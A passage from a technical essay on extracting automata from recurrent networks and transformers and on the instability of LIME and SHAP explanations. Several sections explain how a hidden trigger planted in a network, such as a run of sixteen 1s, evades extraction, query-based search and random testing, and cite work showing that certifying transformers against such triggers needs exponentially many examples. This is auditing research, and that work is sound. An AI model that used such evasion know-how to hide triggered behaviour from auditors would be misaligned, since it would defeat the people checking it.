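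Someone who can measure $x$ can predict more letters, but only for a while. Cutting the range of $x$ at 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854 gives four regions that are equally wide in $u$. The current region determines the current letter and the next one. But $x$ then moves to one of two regions with equal probability, so the third letter is still a coin toss. With $2^k$ such regions, the first $k$ letters are certain and the next is a coin toss. Kolen likewise claims that in chaotic networks generally, some regions eventually split into several paths, however small the regions are.

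Jacobsson tested how much refinement gains in practice. He used the rule $x \to ax(1-x)$ for six values of $a$ between 3.7 and 4, recorded whether $x$ rose or fell, and had a program split regions round after round. He then ran each automaton alongside the system on new sequences until its first mistake. Later automata generally lasted longer, but the number of states grew exponentially, and at $a = 4$ the program ran out of memory after 15 rounds. (Some other values were easy. At 3.85, three states predicted the record indefinitely.)

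In such systems a finite automaton has to contain probabilities, so their presence is weak evidence of how well someone built it. They can still mislead readers into thinking that no rule exists, when the rule here is a single short formula.

One response to Kolen is to keep the network's own calculation of hidden states and use regions only to predict the next symbol. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried this on the output of a chaotic laser, reduced to four symbols. They grouped the hidden states and counted which symbol of the data followed each group. On their measure of error, 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is the score for guessing uniformly. The trained networks scored 0.14 on new data, and so did the tables of counts made from them. (An earlier paper by Tiňo and Koteles (1999), *Extracting finite-state representations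 from recurrent neural networks trained on chaotic symbolic sequences*, had built full stochastic automata from networks trained on data of this kind.)

Tables made from *untrained* networks scored 0.17, better than the 0.20 of the best conventional model that predicts from recent symbols. Tiňo and colleagues attribute this to the small random weights with which training usually starts. These weights shrink the distance between hidden states at every step, so sequences that end in the same symbols lead to nearby states, whatever came before. Neat clusters are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a rule. Tiňo and colleagues recommend judging how much a network has learned by comparing its performance with that of tables made before training and of conventional models.

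### How the choice of regions affects apparent complexity

Kolen's second objection concerns the kind of automaton one finds. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. The record consists of runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly the same length. Because the wheel may spin at any speed, the runs can be any length, so a machine that recognises all such records has to count the r's and compare them with the l's. No finite automaton can do this, but a *context-free grammar*, the next class up in Noam Chomsky's hierarchy of formal languages, can.

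If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the record has three runs of nearly equal length. No context-free grammar can match three counts, so this record requires the next class up, the context-sensitive grammars. The wheel is the same, but its apparent complexity depends on how the observer divides the circle. Kolen and Pollack call this the observers' paradox and conclude that a physical system has no computational complexity apart from a way of observing it. They got the same two results from a single deterministic system whose speed drifts according to the rule $4x(1-x)$.

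The example applies less well to recurrent networks than to wheels. Jacobsson reports Tiňo's objection that the argument also divides continuous time into steps, whereas these networks already run in steps, though he thinks the underlying problem remains. The choice of regions also can't change what a network outputs. It does affect how many states and probabilities a surrogate needs, so those numbers depend on both the network and the regions, much as whether a residual counts as noise depends on the tests applied to it.

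Taking the regions from the network itself can make the choice less arbitrary. *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) trains networks with as few nonlinear units as possible. The regions in which such a network is exactly linear serve as symbols, and the resulting code provably preserves important topological properties of the system.

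### Splitting states until the probabilities disappear

If a fraction in the table arises because a region groups hidden states with different futures, splitting the region should remove the fraction. Jacobsson's program CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor) automates this test. It begins with all the hidden states in one region. In each round, it finds automaton states whose output or next state is ambiguous, labels their recorded hidden states by what happened next, and splits the regions to separate hidden states with different labels. It then merges automaton states that the recorded futures don't distinguish, and it stops when every probability is 0 or 1.

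Its automata are *substochastic*, meaning the probabilities for a given state and symbol may add up to less than 1. If the network never read a certain word in a certain region, all the entries for that pair are zero, so the table distinguishes unobserved transitions from transitions that varied.

Jacobsson, Frank and Federici (2007), in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied CrySSMEx to a network with a recurrent layer of 1,000 units. The network had learned to predict the next word in a language of 30 words, including singular and plural nouns and verbs, "that", and a marker for the end of a sentence. In its training sentences, words for females were always subjects and words for males always objects. The 200 recorded sentences reversed these roles, as in "boys that see girl like woman". The network's top prediction for these sentences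 was always a word that could grammatically come next.

The starting automaton has one state and gives only the overall frequency of each kind of word. The first refinement has five states. After "that", it moves with probability 0.75 to a state that predicts a plural verb and with probability 0.25 to one that predicts a singular verb. The verb always agreed with the noun before "that", but the automaton shows a split because it puts singular and plural nouns in the same state. Someone who saw only this automaton might conclude that the network doesn't track grammatical number, or that it guesses. The next refinement, with seven states, sends "boy" and "man" to one state and "boys" and "men" to another, and after "that" each leads to the right kind of verb every time.

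This is a clear example of a systematic rule that a stochastic surrogate represented as chance until one more round of splitting exposed it. The second refinement still has fractional probabilities elsewhere. "Girls", for instance, goes to each of the two noun states half the time. No recorded sentence has "that" after a word for females, so the recordings can't show whether the network keeps track of such a noun's number. There could be another rule behind the 0.5, and splitting the same data further would not settle the question.

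Small probabilities can also be informative. In the first refinement, the network predicts the end of the sentence after "woman" with a probability of 0.04. This prediction was correct, even though no training sentence ended with a word for a female. Dismissing every probability below 5 per cent as noise would hide it, and Jacobsson and colleagues single it out as particularly interesting.

### Rules and accidents

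CrySSMEx ran until iteration 38, when no probabilities were left. By then the automata had become more accurate but very hard to read. When several next words are grammatical, the network's choice among them depends on details of the sentence so far, and describing those details takes many states.

Jacobsson and colleagues also point out that the program ignores how often a transition occurred, and that many of the later states rest on little data. The 200 sentences of seven symbols each gave 1,400 steps. An automaton with 40 states and 30 words can have 1,200 different transitions, so many of them could easily have been seen once or not at all. A transition seen once always has a probability of 1, and looks as certain as one seen a hundred times.

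An example appears as early as the second refinement, where the end-of-sentence marker leads from one state to an unusual state with a probability of 0.04. The only way out of that unusual state is a word for a female, but every recorded sentence begins with a word for a male. Jacobsson and colleagues conclude that the transition must come from the last sentence, after which the recording stopped. The table does not distinguish this 0.04, which results from where the recording ended, from the 0.04 for "woman", which results from the network's behaviour.

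At the extreme, a program could remove all the probabilities by giving every recorded hidden state its own region, which would just memorise the data. A deterministic automaton is therefore not enough to show that the splits correspond to rules. The splits also have to hold on new sequences, as Jacobsson's did for the chaotic systems. Even without such a check, the split between singular and plural has good support because it applies throughout the 200 sentences and matches the grammar, but there is much less evidence for the last states to appear.

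Splitting can also stop too early, because it only resolves contradictions in the recordings. If someone records the example network on 10,000 random inputs, the trigger will probably not change the output on any of them, as in the earlier test of the XOR surrogate. The two states for matching bits then always lead to an output of 0, so there is no contradiction and the program doesn't separate them. The resulting automaton has five states, no probabilities and no trigger.

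### What the number of states shows

The number of states needed to remove the probabilities can be informative. Frank and Jacobsson compared two networks with identical recurrent layers of 100 units. In one, the weights for incoming words reflected how often words occurred next to each other in the training sentences, so similar words had similar effects. The other used the same weights, shuffled. Both read 5,400 sentences with the same seven-symbol structure. CrySSMEx reached a deterministic automaton with six states after three rounds for the first network, and one with 190 states after twelve rounds for the shuffled network. Some of this difference, but not all, may come from the crude way the program divides regions.

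Here the stochastic automata were more useful than the final one. After one round, the shuffled network's automaton had three states. After reading a noun in the first state, it predicted another noun more than 29 per cent of the time, which is ungrammatical and was an error made by the network itself. The seven-state automaton from the second round helped explain a different failure. The network rarely predicted the end of a sentence at the right point unless the last noun was a word for females, and in the test sentences that noun was always a word for males. A reader could hardly have worked this out from the final automaton, which had 190 states and no probabilities.

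The number of states an automaton needs depends much less on the network's number of units than on how the network behaves. In Jacobsson's thesis, 19 states were enough to reproduce everything he recorded from a network with 1,000 hidden units and very small random weights. With larger random weights, the number of states sometimes seemed to grow without limit. Extracting an automaton from the rule $4x(1-x)$, whose state is a single number, exhausted the computer's memory.

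Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, used this grouping to test whether a network follows a finite rule at all. They trained small networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. Their method first divides the hidden states into an "accept" region and a "reject" region. It then repeatedly splits each region according to where its members go after a 0 and after a 1. They prove that the resulting automaton models the network exactly if the splitting reaches a point where, for each symbol, all members of a region go to the same region. The automaton and the network start in the same region and each symbol moves both to the same next region, so they agree on strings of any length, whereas CrySSMEx guarantees agreement only on the recorded data.

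If the network follows no finite rule, the splitting never ends. A computer can only work on a grid of points, so Blair and Pollack compared a grid of 200 by 200 with one of 500 by 500. For one network, both grids gave two states, which suggests a finite rule. A second network had already learned all its training strings, but the coarse grid gave 7,123 states and the fine grid gave 39,200. After further training, both grids gave three states. In a third network, one round of training that moved the weights by only 0.004 reduced the automaton from 2,564 states to four, although the network classified the training strings correctly before and after.

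*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) extracted faithful automata from networks trained on the same family of languages. Extraction worked better when training continued after a network had learned its language perfectly, because the extra training compressed the hidden states. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a small automaton can describe it.

The grid test isn't always reliable even for small networks. In one case the coarse grid gave 21 states and the fine one seven, so some of the coarse grid's distinctions came from the grid rather than the network. The test also can't be used on large networks. Blair and Pollack's networks had two hidden units, and a grid with 200 points per unit would need $200^{1000}$ points for a network with 1,000 units. For networks of that size, one has to rely on a sample of sequences, either recorded in advance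 or chosen along the way by querying the network.

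## Automata learned by querying the network

Grouping methods use recorded hidden states to infer whether two inputs have put a network into the same state. One can also test this directly by appending the same symbols to both inputs and checking whether the outputs ever differ. L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, builds a whole automaton from such tests. It uses a "teacher" that answers two types of query about an unknown automaton. For a *membership query*, the teacher reports whether the automaton accepts a particular string. For an *equivalence query*, which proposes a complete automaton, the teacher either confirms the proposal or supplies a *counterexample*, a string on which the proposed automaton is wrong.

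For example, a network might read strings of 0s and 1s and accept those in which the number of 1s is divisible by three. L* keeps an *observation table* with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each cell records whether the network accepts that prefix followed by that suffix, and L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state.

The table starts with only the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The network accepts the empty string, which contains no 1s. L* then tries each one-symbol extension. The network accepts 0, so 0 belongs to the same state as the empty string. It rejects 1, which matches no existing row, so 1 gets its own. It also rejects 10 and 11, and both match the row for 1. The table is now *closed*, meaning that every extension matches some row. It is also *consistent*, meaning that prefixes with identical rows still match after any further symbol. L*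 therefore proposes an automaton with two states, which accepts a string only if it has no 1s at all. The string 111 is a counterexample, and L* responds by adding the suffix 1 as a new column, which separates 1 from 11:

| Prefix | Nothing added | 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |

These three rows give the correct automaton.

### Searching for counterexamples

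Running the network answers a membership query, but there is no easy way to answer an equivalence query. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) replaces the equivalence query with a search. The program builds a second, rough automaton by grouping the network's hidden states, and explores it alongside the automaton L* proposes, starting with short strings. When the two automata disagree on a string, the program runs the network on it. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample, and if the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its groups.

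The search was tested on two recurrent networks that recognise balanced parentheses with letters in between. Both networks classified about 44,600 training strings without error. L* ran for up to 400 seconds on each network, taking its counterexamples either from the search or from random strings. With the search, the automata matched the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings and handled parentheses nested eight deep. With random strings, they matched on 87 and 94 per cent and handled nesting two and three deep. The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepts.

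Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100 per cent accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepts "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no counterexamples in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. This is unsurprising, since the alphabet has 38 characters and only about one random string in two million ends in ".net". The test set missed these errors because it consisted of valid addresses and slightly altered copies of them.

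The automaton for the email network was useless as a surrogate. Its last version had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. An auditor would still have learned a lot from the counterexamples.

The search can still miss a trigger because it follows only one hidden state from each group. If a recurrent version of the example network is in the same group after 00 and after 001, the search never continues to the sixteen 1s that set off the trigger. L* would find the trigger immediately if its table had a column for sixteen 1s, because it tries every column after every prefix, including 00. Whether the table ever gets that column depends on the counterexamples.

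*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows how many examples it takes to rule out such triggers. Adding one gate to a circuit, or one attention head to a simplified transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), is enough to change the output for a single pattern of $t$ bits. Each example rules out a trigger for only one pattern, so ruling out all of them takes at least $2^t$ examples. For bits 3 to 18 of the example network, $t$ is 16, so it takes at least 65,536 examples.

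They also found rare errors that nobody had planted. They trained 150 transformers to check sums of two 10-bit numbers, and ten of those that passed every training and validation check still made errors on a larger test set, typically five each. No two of the ten were wrong on the same input. Ten well-chosen inputs would have been enough to expose all ten models, but random sampling would have needed 3,010,601 inputs, about 96 per cent of the test set, for a 95 per cent chance of exposing them all.

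Those errors were concentrated in a few kinds of input, although they could pass for noise. For each pair of numbers, the test included the correct sum and eleven versions of it with one bit changed. The correct sums and the versions with one of the three highest bits changed made up a third of the test set, but 90 per cent of the inputs on which any of the ten failed.

### Probabilities copied from the network

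An automaton that only accepts or rejects can't represent a language model's next-token probabilities. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapted L* to produce a *probabilistic deterministic finite automaton*. Each state has a list of next-token probabilities, but the current state and the token together determine the next state. The cells of the observation table hold the network's own probabilities, so copying them does not disguise systematic behaviour as randomness.

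The loss comes from merging similar rows. A recurrent network can produce slightly different probabilities after every input, so requiring exact matches could create endless new states. Weiss and colleagues therefore treat two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a *tolerance*, usually 0.1.

Suppose a network generates strings that begin with b 98 per cent of the time and with a 2 per cent of the time. After b it always generates c and stops. After a it generates c with probability 0.95 and x with probability 0.05, and x is always followed by y. One string in a thousand is therefore axy. The rows for a and b differ by at most 0.05, so the program treats them as equal. It handles the more common prefix, b, first. When it gets to a, it finds that the row matches b's and doesn't extend a, so it never queries ax.

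The program then draws 500 strings from the network as a substitute for the equivalence query. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of them is axy. In that case the final automaton always predicts c after either letter, and x has disappeared. If axy does turn up, the program adds it to the table, but a and b still share a state. (A separate threshold prevents it from splitting states over very unlikely continuations.) The state's probabilities are averages weighted by how common each prefix is, so x gets

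$$0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$$

after either letter. The network writes x only after a, but the automaton shows it as a one-in-a-thousand accident that can follow both letters. This automaton is nevertheless within the tolerance after every string the network can write.

Something similar happened with one of the real networks, which had learned the first non-practice language of the Sequence Prediction Challenge (SPiCe). At a tolerance of 0.1, the program accepted an automaton with a single state, which gives the same probabilities whatever came before. Its most likely next token differed from the network's 37.6 per cent of the time. With the tolerance halved and the thresholds for unlikely continuations set to zero, the automaton had 152 states, and its most likely next token differed 9.3 per cent of the time. Most of the apparent randomness was therefore due to the settings,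 though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tolerance from that of the thresholds.

A tolerance also makes merging somewhat arbitrary. With a tolerance of 0.1, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.58, and 0.58 matches 0.66, but 0.50 doesn't match 0.66, so the program has to choose which to merge. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (2022) rounds probabilities into fixed bins instead. That removes the ambiguity, but two nearly equal probabilities can then fall on opposite sides of a bin boundary and count as different.

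### Weighted automata and what truncation discards

A different method produces a *weighted automaton*, which calculates a number for each string by multiplying matrices. Every symbol has a matrix $M$ with one row and one column per state, and the value of a string $w_1 \dots w_n$ is

$$f(w) = \lambda^\top M_{w_1} \cdots M_{w_n}\, \mu,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ hold the starting and final weights. The product adds up the weights of all possible paths through the states, so the automaton is usually in a mixture of states.

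*Spectral learning* finds these matrices from a table called the *Hankel matrix*, whose entry for a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$ is the network's value for the string $ps$. According to *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020), this infinite matrix has finite rank exactly when some weighted automaton computes the network's function, and the rank is the number of states required. In practice, one fills in a finite block, splits it into simple patterns ordered by size (its singular value decomposition), and keeps the largest few.

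The strings from the last example show what the smaller patterns may contain. With rows for the prefixes a and b, and columns for the suffixes c and xy, the block is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.019 & 0.001 \\ 0.98 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its two patterns have sizes of about 0.98 and 0.001. Keeping only the larger one hardly changes the probabilities of the common strings, but it lowers the probability of axy from one in a thousand to less than one in a million. The string bxy, which the network never produces, becomes more likely than axy, at about two in 100,000. Truncation discards the smaller pattern because its entries are small, although the rule behind them is as definite as the rule for the common strings.

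Weiss and colleagues compared both methods on recurrent networks trained on ten SPiCe languages. They also included *n-grams*, simple tables that predict the next token from the last few. One measure was the *word error rate*, the share of positions at which the surrogate's top token differs from the network's. The other was a ranking score that compares the top five tokens, with more credit for the higher places and 1 as a perfect result. Four of the ten languages show the range:

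| Language | Measure | L* with tolerance | Spectral | N-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 | Word error rate | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.096 |
| | Ranking score | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| SPiCe 2 | Word error rate | 0.080 | 0.263 | 0.278 |
| | Ranking score | 0.972 | 0.893 | 0.894 |
| SPiCe 9 | Word error rate | 0.503 | 0.303 | 0.123 |
| | Ranking score | 0.721 | 0.877 | 0.961 |
| SPiCe 14 | Word error rate | 0.442 | 0.531 | 0.079 |
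| | Ranking score | 0.716 | 0.653 | 0.977 |

L* beat spectral learning on eight of the ten languages by both measures, although three of those wins came with specially adjusted settings. The n-grams beat both methods on six languages, often by a wide margin. They did worst on three extra languages that require remembering information indefinitely, where they were wrong 12 to 19 per cent of the time, while L* recovered the exact structure with nine states or fewer.

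Neither measure helps much in finding rare branches. In the example, x is never the network's top token, so an automaton that omits x still has a word error rate of zero.

### Automata from transformers

In principle, every language model that always picks its top token has an exact deterministic surrogate. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a model with a limited context is equivalent to a finite automaton with one state for each possible context. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000, that automaton would have about $10^{4699}$ states.

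Transformers are harder to match with an automaton because they don't have a hidden state that they update symbol by symbol. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) describes them as inherently non-deterministic, because the numbers that represent a symbol depend on its position in the string. That dependence is fixed, so the same string always gives the same result. Like bit 2 in the example network, position looks like a source of randomness only if one ignores it. The paper handles this dependence by fitting an intermediate model that does have a state, then extracting an automaton from that model.

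In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) object that such an automaton reflects the intermediate model's states. They applied Weiss and colleagues' search directly to the numbers a transformer uses to calculate its output, and recovered the intended automaton from 19 of 21 small transformers trained on seven simple languages.

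One of those languages consists of strings with an odd number of 1s. The extraction returned the correct automaton for two of the three transformers trained on it. The transformers' mistakes depended heavily on length. They had trained on strings of 32 symbols, and on test strings of 100 symbols they made no mistakes on roughly the first 17 symbols. Near the end of those strings, the extracted automata agreed with the transformers only about half the time, which on its own would suggest that the transformers were guessing. The pattern is visible when the errors are sorted by position, but not in an overall fidelity of 50 per cent.

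Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, found a surrogate that looked perfect because the learning program had never run the network on certain inputs. They extracted grammars for nested brackets with a method that records "reject" for any string with unmatched brackets. For a transformer trained on balanced parentheses, the method produced a two-rule grammar that describes balanced parentheses exactly. They ran the transformer on 78 of the unbalanced strings that the program had skipped, and it accepted 33. When they let the program learn from these kinds of outputs, it tried 12,001 unbalanced strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535.

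Those strings weren't a random sample, so the figures don't measure the transformer's overall error rate. They do show that the two-rule grammar was poor evidence of what the transformer had learned. A network that accepted every string would have produced the same grammar.

Some extractions involve larger models. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) applies probabilistic automata to GPT-2, an early language model, while restricting the model's output. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small automata from logs of language-model agents by recording which step directly follows which, and proposes them for safety auditing. These automata contain only steps that occurred in the logs, so they can't show behaviour whose trigger never came up. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 language models with spectral, n-gram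 and other predictors on sequences from 75 random processes. No single predictor matched the models in every setting.

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) want to verify language models by proving things about automata instead. They show that a recurrent network can calculate attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens, by keeping running totals. (Their formulas divide by the total weight once too often, but dropping the last division fixes this.) They then fill in a Hankel matrix for all strings up to a chosen length and truncate it. They haven't run the method on a real transformer, so there are no fidelity figures. With 50,000 tokens and a length limit of just two, the matrix would have about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries, too many to compute in practice.

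The guarantee covers the network as well as the automaton, but only for a one-layer transformer and strings within the length limit. If the discarded part of the matrix has size at most $\eta$, the automaton's value for any such string differs from the network's by at most a constant times $\eta$. Long strings have very small probabilities, so the automaton could assign one of them a probability of zero and still be within the bound.

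Agarwal and colleagues also propose a test that draws samples from any language model and checks whether its distribution is close to that of a known automaton. They state that the test accepts whenever the total difference is below a chosen $\varepsilon$ and rejects whenever it is above. However, the procedure it relies on has no guarantee for differences between $\varepsilon/3$ and $\varepsilon$. Even if the test correctly found a difference below 0.01, the model could still behave differently from the automaton in up to one output in 200.

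## Why LIME and SHAP explanations change from run to run

While automata imitate a network on every string it might read, LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, fit a simple formula around a single input, such as one loan application, to show which features influenced the network's output. Both usually rely on random samples, so someone who explains the same decision twice may get two different explanations, even though the network gave the same output both times. Drawing more samples reduces this variation but does not fix a mismatch between the formula and the network, so an explanation can become perfectly repeatable and still miss the network's rule.

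### Where the random samples come in

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For a network $f$ and an input $x$, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Each $z$ is a *perturbation*, a randomly altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ is a simplified version of $z$ that records which features of $x$ it keeps. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ decreases as the distance $D$ between $z$ and $x$ grows, and the *kernel width* $\sigma$ sets how quickly. The term $\Omega$ penalises complicated models, usually by allowing only a few features to have nonzero coefficients.

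To explain how a classifier labels a newsgroup post, for example, LIME makes several thousand copies of the post, deletes random words from each, runs the classifier on them and fits a linear formula to the results. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. Only the choice of deletions is random, so the same deletions always give the same explanation.

SHAP is the work of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the $M$ features, and a set $S$ of them is a *coalition*. Its value $v(S)$ is the network's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others take values from a set of background data. The *Shapley value* of feature $i$ is

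$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

which is the average change in the output when feature $i$ joins, over all the orders in which the features could join.

There are $2^M$ coalitions, so computing this sum exactly is often too expensive. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP method obtains the same values from a linear regression like LIME's, in which each perturbation is a coalition with the weight

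$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so the formula has to match the network's average output when no features are known and its actual output when all of them are. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight among the rest. With 18 features, a coalition of one has about 13,000 times the weight of a coalition of nine.

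Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all the coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values, so the same network, input and background data always give the same numbers. These values still depend on the definition of $v$. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), KernelSHAP by default treats the features as independent. Results vary between runs when KernelSHAP samples coalitions to save time, or when the user draws new background data for each run. According to *shapr* (2025), a software package for Shapley values, the sampled version converges on the exact answer, and including the complement of every sampled coalition greatly reduces the variance.

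*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured how much SHAP values vary between runs. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, gave identical values in ten runs on the same input, a variance of 0.000. KernelSHAP had a variance of 0.007. The variance between different models was much larger, at 0.145, so sampling accounted for very little of the disagreement in this study.

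### Reruns, settings and neighbours

People call an explanation unstable if it changes when they rerun the method on the same input, change a setting such as the kernel width, or move to a nearby input. Only the change between reruns is pure sampling error.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures agreement between LIME reruns with a common metric, the average rank correlation between all pairs of runs. Reported agreement varies widely for both LIME and SHAP. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP gave practically the same values every time on two datasets. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), however, two runs of the same SHAP estimator give different main reasons for a neural network's confident prediction that a loan applicant is a bad risk. The study found such changes across several datasets and types of model.

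Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) showed earlier, in *S-LIME*, that LIME's explanations can change from run to run. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to tell malignant tumours from benign ones using 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one patient, with 1,000 perturbations each time, and recorded the five most important features from each run. Only three features were in the top five every time.

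S-LIME reduces this instability by changing how LIME picks its features. LIME adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with whatever the features already chosen don't explain. S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would probably still beat the runner-up on a fresh set of perturbations. If not, it draws more perturbations and starts the selection again. When $n$ perturbations give a p-value of $p$ and the target is $\alpha$, it needs about $n(Z_\alpha/Z_p)^2$ perturbations, where $Z_\alpha$ and $Z_p$ are the matching points on the standard normal curve. For example, if 1,000 perturbations give a p-value of 0.2 and the target is 0.05, S-LIME needs about 3,800.

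Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods over 20 repeats, scoring the agreement between runs as the number of features two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. A score of 1 means every run picked the same features. They also tested a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 600 features covering 24 hours of hospital records.

| Features compared | Tumours: LIME | Tumours: S-LIME | Sepsis, first patient: LIME | Sepsis, first patient: S-LIME |
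|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Top 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

S-LIME could use up to 10,000 perturbations for the tumours and 100,000 for sepsis. Much of the improvement therefore came from more data, as one would expect if the variation was sampling error. Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, found the same with image classifiers. They fitted many LIME surrogates to one image and compared how each ranked the image's eight regions. The surrogates agreed more when each was fitted to more perturbations, but fitting more surrogates did not make them agree.

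Zhou and colleagues say that S-LIME controls only the sampling variation, and they warn that a linear formula with a few features may not suit a recurrent network at all. In that case, S-LIME would give the same unsuitable formula every time. A user can get perfect repeatability with even less computation by fixing the random seed, but learns nothing about the network by doing so.

### When the wrong answer is the stable one

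Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on data whose rules they knew. Each point had eight features. A decision tree used the first three to sort the points into six leaves, and a different set of three features determined the label in each leaf. As printed, the labelling formula would give every point the same label, so the experiment presumably used a different threshold. They trained a random forest on the data, picked one point in each leaf, and ran LIME 100 times on each point, recording the top three features.

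LIME mostly selected the three features that sort the points into leaves and matter across the whole dataset. On three of the six leaves, these masked the features that determined the label locally. More runs wouldn't have helped, because the default neighbourhood covered several leaves. When Zhang and colleagues made the neighbourhood ten times narrower on the fifth leaf, LIME recovered the three local features. With a different type of tree model, LIME also recovered much of the local pattern in the narrower neighbourhood, but it still selected one of the sorting features.

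Both answers describe the model, but over different regions. The example network shows the effect exactly. Take the input that starts with 11, followed by eight 1s and eight 0s, so that it is far from the trigger. The network's output is 0. Suppose that each perturbation flips every bit with probability $p$. If bit 1 stays at 1, the output is 1 only when bit 2 flips, which has probability $p$. If bit 1 flips to 0, the output is 1 unless bit 2 also flips, which has probability $1-p$. Leaving aside the trigger, the best linear weight for bit 1 is therefore

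$$p-(1-p)=-(1-2p).$$

With a 1 per cent chance of flipping each bit, bit 1 has a weight of −0.98, so it looks decisive. Its weight is −0.5 at 25 per cent and zero at 50 per cent. Bit 2 has the same weights. More sampling would not make these figures agree, because each is correct for its own neighbourhood.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found in *OptiLIME* that narrowing the neighbourhood, by reducing the kernel width, improves the fit of LIME's surrogate model but makes its explanations less repeatable. Their method therefore lets the user set a minimum fit and then finds the widest kernel that achieves it. The example network shows the same trade-off. If LIME draws uniformly random inputs and uses weights to imitate a 25 per cent chance of flipping each bit, 5,000 perturbations are only about as informative as 90 equally weighted ones.

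Data preparation also affects explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then rounded their ages into a few bins before passing them to the forest. For 120 people, Patel compared the resulting change in their explanations with the change from rerunning each method. With three equally wide bins, the importance that SHAP gave to age typically changed by 59 times as much as it did between reruns, although the predicted class changed for only 5.8 per cent of people. For LIME, the figure was about three times. Part of SHAP's larger change is expected, because the forest received a different age and Shapley values have to add up to the output. With five or ten equally wide bins, LIME's change was smaller than the change between reruns, and without that comparison it would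 have looked like an effect of the binning.

Differences between the explanations of nearby inputs can also reflect real differences in the network's behaviour. If bit 1 of the example input changes from 1 to 0, the weight of bit 2 correctly changes from negative to positive, because setting bit 2 to 1 lowers the output when bit 1 is 1 and raises it when bit 1 is 0. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of the two inputs.

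This complicates a result from Slack and colleagues, whose Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP were on average 53 per cent more stable than the originals. They measured stability by the largest difference between the explanations of an input and its close neighbours, divided by the distance between the inputs. This measure combines sampling error with real differences in how the network treats the two inputs, and it would give a perfect score to a method that always returned zeros.

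### BayesLIME and the error that never goes away

The Bayesian versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, are useful here because they report sampling error and misfit as separate quantities. Their full model is

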